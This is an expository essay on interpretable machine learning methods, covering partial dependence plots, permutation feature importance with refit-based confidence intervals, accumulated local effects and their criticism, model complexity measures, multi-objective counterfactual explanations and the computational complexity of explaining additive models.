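In the thesis's concluding remarks, Molnar observes that researchers increasingly interpret the output of interpretation methods as real-world effects. He considers the models and methods "not ready for this use case". Researchers can easily read the output this way without noticing. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), which counts PDP among the most popular techniques, states that a PDP "elucidates the nature of the relationship between target and feature", but strictly, it shows the relationship between the feature and the prediction.

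One requirement is that the model generalises. In an example from the pitfalls chapter, a linear regression misses a curved relationship and a random forest overfits, and the PDPs of both differ visibly from the true curves. The PDPs of a support vector machine, which has low training and test error, come closest.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, ask what exactly such plots should be close to. Their answer is to apply the same definitions to the true function $f(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, the average target for given feature values. The ground-truth PDP is

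$$PD_f(x) = E_{X_C}\big[f(x, X_C)\big],$$

and the ground-truth PFI is the rise in loss when one shuffles the feature and predicts with $f$. Nobody knows $f$ in a real application, but the definition makes it possible to say how far an estimate is off and why.

The definition does not guarantee that the ground truth is worth knowing. If features depend on each other, the ground-truth PDP also averages over combinations of feature values that may be impossible, and $f$ has no clear meaning there. The researchers leave this question aside.

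An estimated PDP can differ from the ground truth for three reasons. The learning algorithm may be systematically wrong (bias), the model may depend on the particular training data (variance), and the average uses a finite number of data points. Leaving out the last of these, the expected squared error is

$$E_F\big[(PD_f(x) - PD_{\hat f}(x))^2\big] = \big(PD_f(x) - E_F[PD_{\hat f}(x)]\big)^2 + V_F\big[PD_{\hat f}(x)\big],$$

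where $F$ is the distribution of models that the same algorithm would produce from different training data. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

Most interpretation methods treat the model as fixed, so they can measure only the third error, which comes from computing the plot on a limited number of data points. Adding data points narrows the plot's interval, even though different training data might have produced a different model. The pitfalls chapter gives an example with a random forest trained on 100 data points and a feature that has no effect on the target. The feature's PDP is not flat, and its shape changes when the researchers refit the forest on new data.

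### Refitting the model

To include the variance of the model, Molnar and colleagues refit it several times:

1. Draw a training sample from the dataset, for example by bootstrapping (drawing as many rows as the dataset has, with replacement), and fit the model.
2. Compute the PDP or PFI on the rows that were not drawn.
3. Repeat this about 15 times and average the results.
4. Use the spread of the results to compute a confidence interval.

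The last step needs a correction. The refitted models share much of their training data, so they resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. The variance of the average over $m$ refits is therefore estimated as

$$\hat V = \Big(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\Big)\cdot \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\big(\widehat{PD}_d(x) - \overline{PD}(x)\big)^2,$$

with $n_1$ training rows and $n_2$ test rows. The usual formula lacks the term $n_2/n_1$, which Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed for comparing prediction errors. With 15 refits, each trained on 63.2 per cent of the rows and tested on the rest, it makes the interval about three times as wide.

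The researchers checked the intervals in simulations with 10,000 repetitions. The table shows how often a nominal 95 per cent interval contained the correct value, for bootstrapping with 1,000 data points and a target equal to $x_1 - x_2$ plus noise.

| Model | PDP, uncorrected | PDP, corrected | PFI, uncorrected | PFI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 41% | 89% | 25% | 68% |
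| Random forest | 38% | 87% | 42% | 90% |
| Decision tree | 57% | 96% | 42% | 90% |

The correction is clearly worth making, but it is rough. The PFI intervals for linear regression miss the correct value almost a third of the time, even though the model has the right form. When every refit had fresh data, coverage was about 95 per cent throughout, so the low coverage comes from refits sharing data. More refits don't help beyond a point, because they make the interval narrower without adding information.

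In an application to 1,599 wines, refitting the model changes one of the findings. In a single random forest, alcohol and sulphates appear about equally important for predicted quality. Averaged over 15 forests, alcohol is clearly more important, and the two intervals don't overlap. Refitting also widens the bands around the PDP for alcohol, especially for very weak and very strong wines. The forest had a mean squared error of 0.342, against 0.425 for a linear regression, so it also meets the chapter's requirement of a real gain in performance, at least if a fifth less error matters to wine buyers.

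### The assumption of an unbiased model

The "correct value" in these simulations is the average result over all models that the algorithm might produce, not the ground truth. For the PDP, the two are equal if the model is unbiased, meaning that its predictions equal $f$ on average over many training sets. Refitting can't reveal a bias that all the refitted models share.

For example, the second process in the simulations includes the term $-\sqrt{1-x_2}$, which rises steeply to 0 as $x_2$ approaches 1. The best straight line for this term has the value −0.27 at that point (again a calculation). A linear regression will therefore be 0.27 too low there however much data it is fitted to, and its interval will narrow around the wrong value. In the simulation, the corrected PDP intervals for linear regression still have the same 89 per cent coverage for this process as for the first.

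Permutation feature importance (PFI) can be biased even when the model is unbiased. Molnar and colleagues prove that, with squared loss and an unbiased model, conditional PFI is unbiased, and marginal PFI is unbiased if the feature is independent of the others. Otherwise, the bias of marginal PFI equals the variance of predictions across refitted models on the shuffled data minus that variance on the real data. Refitted models often disagree more where they had no training data, which makes marginal PFI too high.

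The assumption is especially strong for machine learning. Many algorithms are designed to allow some bias because it reduces variance and improves predictions, so a researcher who tunes a model for accuracy may move it further from the condition that inference requires. Confidence intervals in classical regression also assume that the model is right, but statisticians have spent much longer studying how that assumption fails. It seems fair to treat the intervals as a lower limit on the uncertainty about the world, which is still an improvement on a single curve with no interval.

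### Starting from a scientific question

The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2023 with two additional authors (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues 2023). By then the same group had set out a more general account in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues 2022). They argue that many disputes about interpretation methods arise because people confuse two goals. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, so its behaviour for impossible inputs can matter. A scientist wants to learn from the model and needs results that correspond to something in the world. This distinction makes it easier to choose between marginal and conditional methods, because the choice depends on which goal one has.

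For the scientist, Freiesleben and colleagues propose five steps, which they illustrate with data on Portuguese school students. The first is to state the question formally. Here it is how the expected mathematics grade $Y$ varies with the grade in Portuguese, $X_p$, or $E[Y \mid X_p]$. The second is to check whether a perfect model could answer it. A perfect model for squared error returns $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$ for all features together, and averaging over the other features gives

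$$E[Y \mid X_p] = E\big[m(X) \mid X_p\big].$$

The question can therefore be answered if we know how the other features are distributed at each Portuguese grade. A model trained on absolute error would not work, because its ideal prediction is the median rather than the mean. The third step is to choose a method that averages predictions over this distribution, which is the conditional PDP. The last two steps are to estimate the curve from data and to quantify its uncertainty.

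With a neural network in place of $m$, the curve rises mainly between grades 8 and 17. Outside this range there are few students and the intervals are wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model rather than the averaging. The intervals again require an unbiased algorithm, which Freiesleben and colleagues call a "strong and unfortunately not testable assumption".

The example is clear but doesn't show the framework at its most useful. Anyone who wants to know only how mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades could fit a curve to those two columns without the neural network. The framework helps more with questions that involve many features, such as whether one feature adds information beyond all the others. It covers only associations, so the causal regression above would pass all five steps and still not show what happens if someone intervenes.

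Gunnar König, a co-author of both papers, pursues the same idea in a doctoral thesis. König proposes deriving formal rules that link explanations to aspects of the model and the data, and focuses on feature importance. The 2024 guide by Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues contains one such rule, about non-zero conditional PFI.

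## Measuring interpretability along several dimensions

Formal rules can establish what a single explanation implies, but not whether one model or method is more interpretable than another. Critics such as Zachary Lipton, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim object that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability.

Molnar considers two definitions of interpretability. Tim Miller defines it as how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, which leaves "understand" undefined. Kim and colleagues define it as how consistently a person can predict the model's output. Experimenters can measure that, but it leaves out a lot, such as feature importance scores, which are informative but don't enable anyone to predict an output.

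Molnar answers the demand for a single definition of interpretability by separating two uses of the word. As a keyword, it groups research with a shared aim and needs no exact definition, just as nobody has fixed how many layers make a neural network "deep". But a researcher who claims that one method is more interpretable than another needs something to measure, and explanations have no true values to compare them with. Molnar therefore wants researchers to state which aspect of interpretability they mean. Some aspects require experiments with people, such as how fast they finish a task or how often they notice a model's errors. Others can be computed from the prediction function, such as the number of features it uses. This is a good answer, but someone still has to show that the computed aspects matter to people.

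Molnar suggests two other ways to make the field more rigorous. One is to collect case studies and simulations that show where each method fails. He compares this to descriptive statistics, where nobody proves that the median is the correct summary, but everyone knows that outliers distort the mean. The other is to start from axioms. Shapley values are the only solution that satisfies the axioms of efficiency, dummy, symmetry and additivity. The dummy axiom requires a value of zero for any feature that never changes the prediction. One can also check existing methods against an axiom. The ordinary PDP satisfies the dummy axiom, but the conditional PDP violates it because it can slope upwards for a feature the model ignores.

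### Splitting a prediction function into parts

Molnar's own measures start from functional decomposition, which writes a prediction function as a sum of simpler functions:

$$\hat f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + f_{1,\dots,p}(x_1,\dots,x_p).$$

Here $f_0$ is a constant, the $f_j$ are main effects, and all later terms are interactions. There are $2^p$ terms for $p$ features. The sum alone doesn't determine these terms, so a decomposition needs further conditions. For example, the function $x_1x_2$ could be a pure interaction or a main effect $x_1$ plus an interaction $x_1x_2 - x_1$.

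Accumulated local effects (ALE) supply one set of conditions. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, defines the main effect of a feature as

$$f_{j,ALE}(x_j) = \int_{z_{0,j}}^{x_j} E\left[\frac{\partial \hat f(X)}{\partial X_j}\,\Big|\,X_j = z_j\right]dz_j - c_j,$$

where $z_{0,j}$ lies near the feature's minimum and $c_j$ gives the curve a mean of zero. The estimate needs no derivatives:

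1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with equal numbers of data points.
2. For each data point, predict twice, with the feature set to the upper and the lower end of its interval, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and subtract the mean of the resulting curve.

This takes two predictions per data point, regardless of the number of intervals. A PDP with 50 grid values takes 50 predictions per data point. Researchers still use the method in this form. For example, *BRP-GABLE* (2026) plots effects in a survival model with 20 intervals per feature.

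The differences also remove the influence of correlated features. If the model is $x_1 + x_2^2$, $x_2^2$ is the same in both predictions for a data point and cancels out, whereas a conditional PDP for $x_1$ would include it. Apley tests this on 200 data points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal, with a regression tree of 100 leaves. The ALE curves stay close to the true line and parabola, while the PDPs are far off because the tree extrapolates badly.

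The ALE decomposition is unique because its parts don't overlap, in the sense that the ALE main effects of an ALE interaction term are zero everywhere. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) contrasts this with functional ANOVA, an older decomposition that requires an interaction to be uncorrelated with the lower-order effects of the same features. ALE does not guarantee that, so the variances of its parts need not sum to the total variance when features depend on each other.

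### Grömping's criticism of ALE

Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, objects that ALE moves part of an interaction into the main effects when the interacting features are correlated. Her example is the linear model

$$f(x) = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ has mean 10 and $x_2$ has mean 50. The PDP for $x_2$ is a straight line with slope $-0.5 + 0.1\cdot 10 = 0.5$, whatever the correlation. The ALE curve has the same slope if the features are independent. But with a correlation of −0.9 it is $2.3x_2 - 0.018x_2^2$ plus a constant, so its slope falls from 0.86 at $x_2 = 40$ to 0.14 at $x_2 = 60$. With a correlation of +0.9, the slope rises from 0.14 to 0.86 instead. The model is the same in all three cases.

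Apley had already described this behaviour and defended it. For $x_1x_2$ with standard normal features and correlation $\rho$, the PDP of $x_1$ is flat and the ALE main effect is $\rho(x_1^2-1)/2$. (The division by 2 follows from the definition, but Apley's paper omits it.) If $\rho$ is large and positive, data points with a high $x_1$ mostly have a high $x_2$, so raising $x_1$ raises their predictions. Data points with a low $x_1$ mostly have a low $x_2$, so raising $x_1$ lowers their predictions. A parabola describes this better than a flat line. Apley adds that nobody should interpret main effects alone when interactions are strong.

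Grömping answers that the same reasoning would excuse the conditional PDP, which Apley rejects for mixing in the effects of other features. She calls ALE plots "defective" and recommends PDPs with ICE curves, drawn separately for ranges of a correlated feature if necessary. Her own random forests make the choice less clear. When features are strongly correlated, neither the ALE plot nor the PDP reliably matches its theoretical shape, because the forests predict poorly where they had no data. ALE seems defensible as a description of small changes near real data points, but it is harder to defend as a way to separate main effects from interactions, which is how Molnar uses it.

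### Three measures of complexity

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition* (2019), by Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, proposes three measures that work for any model.

The **number of features used** (NF) counts a feature as used if replacing its value with a different one from the dataset changes the prediction for any of a sample of data points. In trials with decision trees for Boston house prices, the count was off by 0.28 features on average with 10 data points and by 0 with 500.

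**Interaction strength** (IAS) is the error that remains when one replaces the model with the sum of its ALE main effects, relative to the error of a constant. With squared loss,

$$IAS = \frac{\sum_i \big(\hat f(x^{(i)}) - f_{ALE1st}(x^{(i)})\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(\hat f(x^{(i)}) - f_0\big)^2},$$

where $f_{ALE1st}$ is the constant $f_0$ plus all main effects. It is zero if the main effects reproduce the model exactly.

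**Main effect complexity** (MEC) measures how complicated the curves are. For each feature, one approximates the ALE curve with straight segments, adding segments until they explain 95 per cent of its variance or reach a set maximum. One then sets slopes to zero where the fit allows it. The score $MEC_j$ is the number of segments plus the number of non-zero slopes, minus one. A straight line scores 1, two sloping segments score 3, and a staircase with four flat steps also scores 3. The MEC of the model is the average over features, weighted by the variance $V_j$ of each curve:

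$$MEC = \frac{\sum_j V_j\, MEC_j}{\sum_j V_j}.$$

(Anyone who implements this should follow the paper's text. The printed algorithm leaves out "1 −" in the formula for explained variance and counts only positive slopes.)

An example from the thesis shows how the measures work. The model is $f(x) = 2 + x_1 + x_2 + x_2x_3$, and the features are independent and standard normal. For the data point (−0.5, 1.5, 1.5), the prediction splits up like this:

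| Part | Value at this point | Variance over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 0 |
| Main effect of $x_1$ | −0.5 | 1 |
| Main effect of $x_2$ | 1.5 | 1 |
| Main effect of $x_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction of $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 2.25 | 1 |
| Sum | 5.25 | 3 |

The figure caption in the thesis gives the product as $x_1x_2$, but this product would be −0.75 here, so it must be a misprint. By the paper's definitions, NF is 3 and IAS is 1/3. MEC is 1 because the two curves with any variance are straight lines. The scores depend on the data. If $x_3$ had a mean of 1 instead of 0, the main effect of $x_2$ would be $2x_2$ and the total variance would be 6, so the same formula would have an IAS of 1/6.

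Grömping's criticism affects IAS directly. The middle column below shows the IAS, computed from its definition, for the model $x_1x_2$ with standard normal features. The last column shows the smallest share of variance that any sum of two curves could leave unexplained.

| Correlation | IAS with ALE | Best possible sum of curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

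The model is the same in every row, but IAS falls from 1 to almost zero as the correlation rises, because ALE assigns more of the product to the main effects. The low value is a reasonable summary for realistic data, since two curves can reproduce the model almost perfectly when the correlation is 0.9. But a model with a low IAS can still have an interaction, and the same two curves would fit badly on data without the correlation.

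Later methods choose the parts differently. *midr* (2025) presents maximum interpretation decomposition, which picks the lower-order terms that leave the least variation unexplained, as in the last column. A solution always exists but may not be unique. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) proves that a unique decomposition exists under a different constraint. Computing the full decomposition is infeasible for models with many features unless they contain only low-order interactions.

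### Choosing a model by several criteria

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl use the measures to select a model that predicts the quality of 4,870 white wines on a scale from 0 to 10. They search over decision trees, support vector machines, regularised linear regressions, random forests and two kinds of boosted model. The search has four objectives: the three complexity measures and the mean absolute error in five-fold cross-validation. After 500 iterations it returns 27 models that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model found is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The researchers show four of them:

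| Model | Error | MEC | IAS | NF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth up to 8 | 0.41 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 11 |
| Boosted trees, depth up to 3 | 0.52 | 4.5 | 0.20 | 11 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Single decision tree | 0.59 | 2 | 0.20 | 4 |

The support vector machine, usually a black box, is practically a linear model here, with straight main effects and no interactions. Someone who wanted a readable model could probably replace it with a linear regression. The most accurate model in the table has an error about 30 per cent lower but depends heavily on interactions. The researchers leave it to the user to decide whether the greater accuracy is worth the added complexity.

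The measures can also be used to choose between equally accurate models. On data about the age of abalone, a support vector machine and a random forest both have a mean squared error of 4.6, but the researchers would prefer the support vector machine because its IAS is 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the forest. However, IAS doesn't show which features interact. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) points out that it is a single figure for the whole model.

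### Low scores and human understanding

The paper reports no experiment with people, and its results suggest that low scores don't guarantee understanding. A linear regression on the superconductivity data has a perfect IAS of 0 and MEC of 1, but uses 81 features. A decision tree of depth two on the abalone data uses one feature and has at most four leaves, so a person could memorise it, but its MEC is 3.0, compared with 1.7 for the random forest. The tree's IAS of 0.02 must be estimation error, because a model with one feature can't have interactions.

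The researchers acknowledge that short trees can score badly because the measures ignore a model's structure. Their narrower claim, that low scores make plots such as PDPs more reliable and compact, is better supported. In a simulation with three models of increasing IAS, the ICE curves deviate more from the PDP as IAS rises. If IAS is zero, the main effect curves fully describe the model's predictions on the data. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023), which continues this line of work, also concedes that a model with low scores may still be complex.

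### Counterfactual explanations with four objectives

*Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), by Susanne Dandl, Molnar, Martin Binder and Bischl, applies the same approach to single predictions. Most earlier methods of finding counterfactuals, such as the changes that would get a loan approved, combined several criteria into one weighted sum, so someone had to set the weights in advance. Dandl and colleagues keep four objectives separate, and the later software package *counterfactuals* (2023) gives them short names:

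| Objective | What the search minimises |
|---|---|
| Validity | Distance from the prediction to the desired range |
| Proximity | Average change per feature, as a share of the feature's range (a changed category counts as 1) |
| Sparsity | Number of changed features |
| Plausibility | Distance to the nearest observed data point, measured in the same way as proximity |

These objectives conflict. A large change to one feature may be sparse but implausible, while reaching a more typical data point may require changing many features. There is usually no single best answer, so the method returns a Pareto set. This set also lets people choose between different changes, some of which they may be unable to make.

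The search is a modified version of NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Create 20 candidates by changing some of the original feature values. Features with a more variable ICE curve for this data point are more likely to change.
2. Combine and mutate the candidates. A tree model for each feature proposes new values that fit the candidate's other features, and some values return to the original at random.
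3. Keep candidates that no other candidate beats, and favour those that differ from the rest in both their objectives and their feature values.
4. Repeat for 175 generations.

In one example, a support vector machine gives a 22-year-old woman who has requested a loan of 5,951 over 48 months a 41 per cent probability of being a good credit risk. The search finds 82 counterfactuals with a probability of at least 50 per cent. All of them shorten the loan, and most also reduce the amount. They show clearly how to raise the model's prediction, but because the model's accuracy is only 0.64, these changes may not make her a better credit risk.

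The researchers compare their method with three others on ten datasets, measuring the share of each other method's answers that theirs beats on the four objectives. It beats every answer from DiCE. Against Recourse, which works only for linear models, the share ranges from 31 to 100 per cent across six datasets, partly because Recourse's answers are often closer to the original data point. The comparison favours the new method because it uses that method's own objectives, but the researchers let it return only ten of the hundreds of answers it can find.

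A Pareto set can also contain absurd answers. For a 48-year-old patient with a predicted diabetes risk of 89 per cent, two of the six displayed answers from the new method make the patient younger, and two lower plasma glucose from 120 to about 3. Recourse also suggests lowering the patient's age, to 28. The plausibility objective averages over eight features, so one absurd value can add at most an eighth to it. Users can prevent impossible changes by fixing features such as age or setting limits. *CountARFactuals* (2024) notes that a counterfactual close to one observed data point may still lie in a region with little data, and uses a generative forest to find more plausible ones.

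### The cost of explaining additive models

Another possible dimension is how much computation an explanation takes. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its individual predictions are computationally easier to answer. Under this definition, linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks, as most people would expect. Whether linear models are more interpretable than decision trees depends on the question.

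*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that even without interactions, how hard a model is to explain depends on the curves it adds up. One problem it studies, similar to the sparsity objective above, is finding the smallest number of features that one must change to get a different classification. In an additive model, it is enough to work out how far each feature alone can push the sum, and then change the features that can push it furthest. This is easy if the curves are splines (smooth piecewise polynomials) or if each feature has only a few possible values. But if the curves are neural networks and the features are continuous, even finding the extremes of a single curve is hard, and the whole problem is NP-complete.

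The difficulty of computing Shapley values also depends on the type of prediction. Bassan and colleagues prove that for a regression with spline curves and independent features, the computation takes polynomial time, because each value is the height of the feature's curve above its average. For classification, the model applies a threshold to the sum, so the features no longer contribute separately and the same task becomes #P-complete, which is generally considered harder than NP-complete. These are worst-case results for exact answers, and anyone can still plot the curves of such a model quickly.
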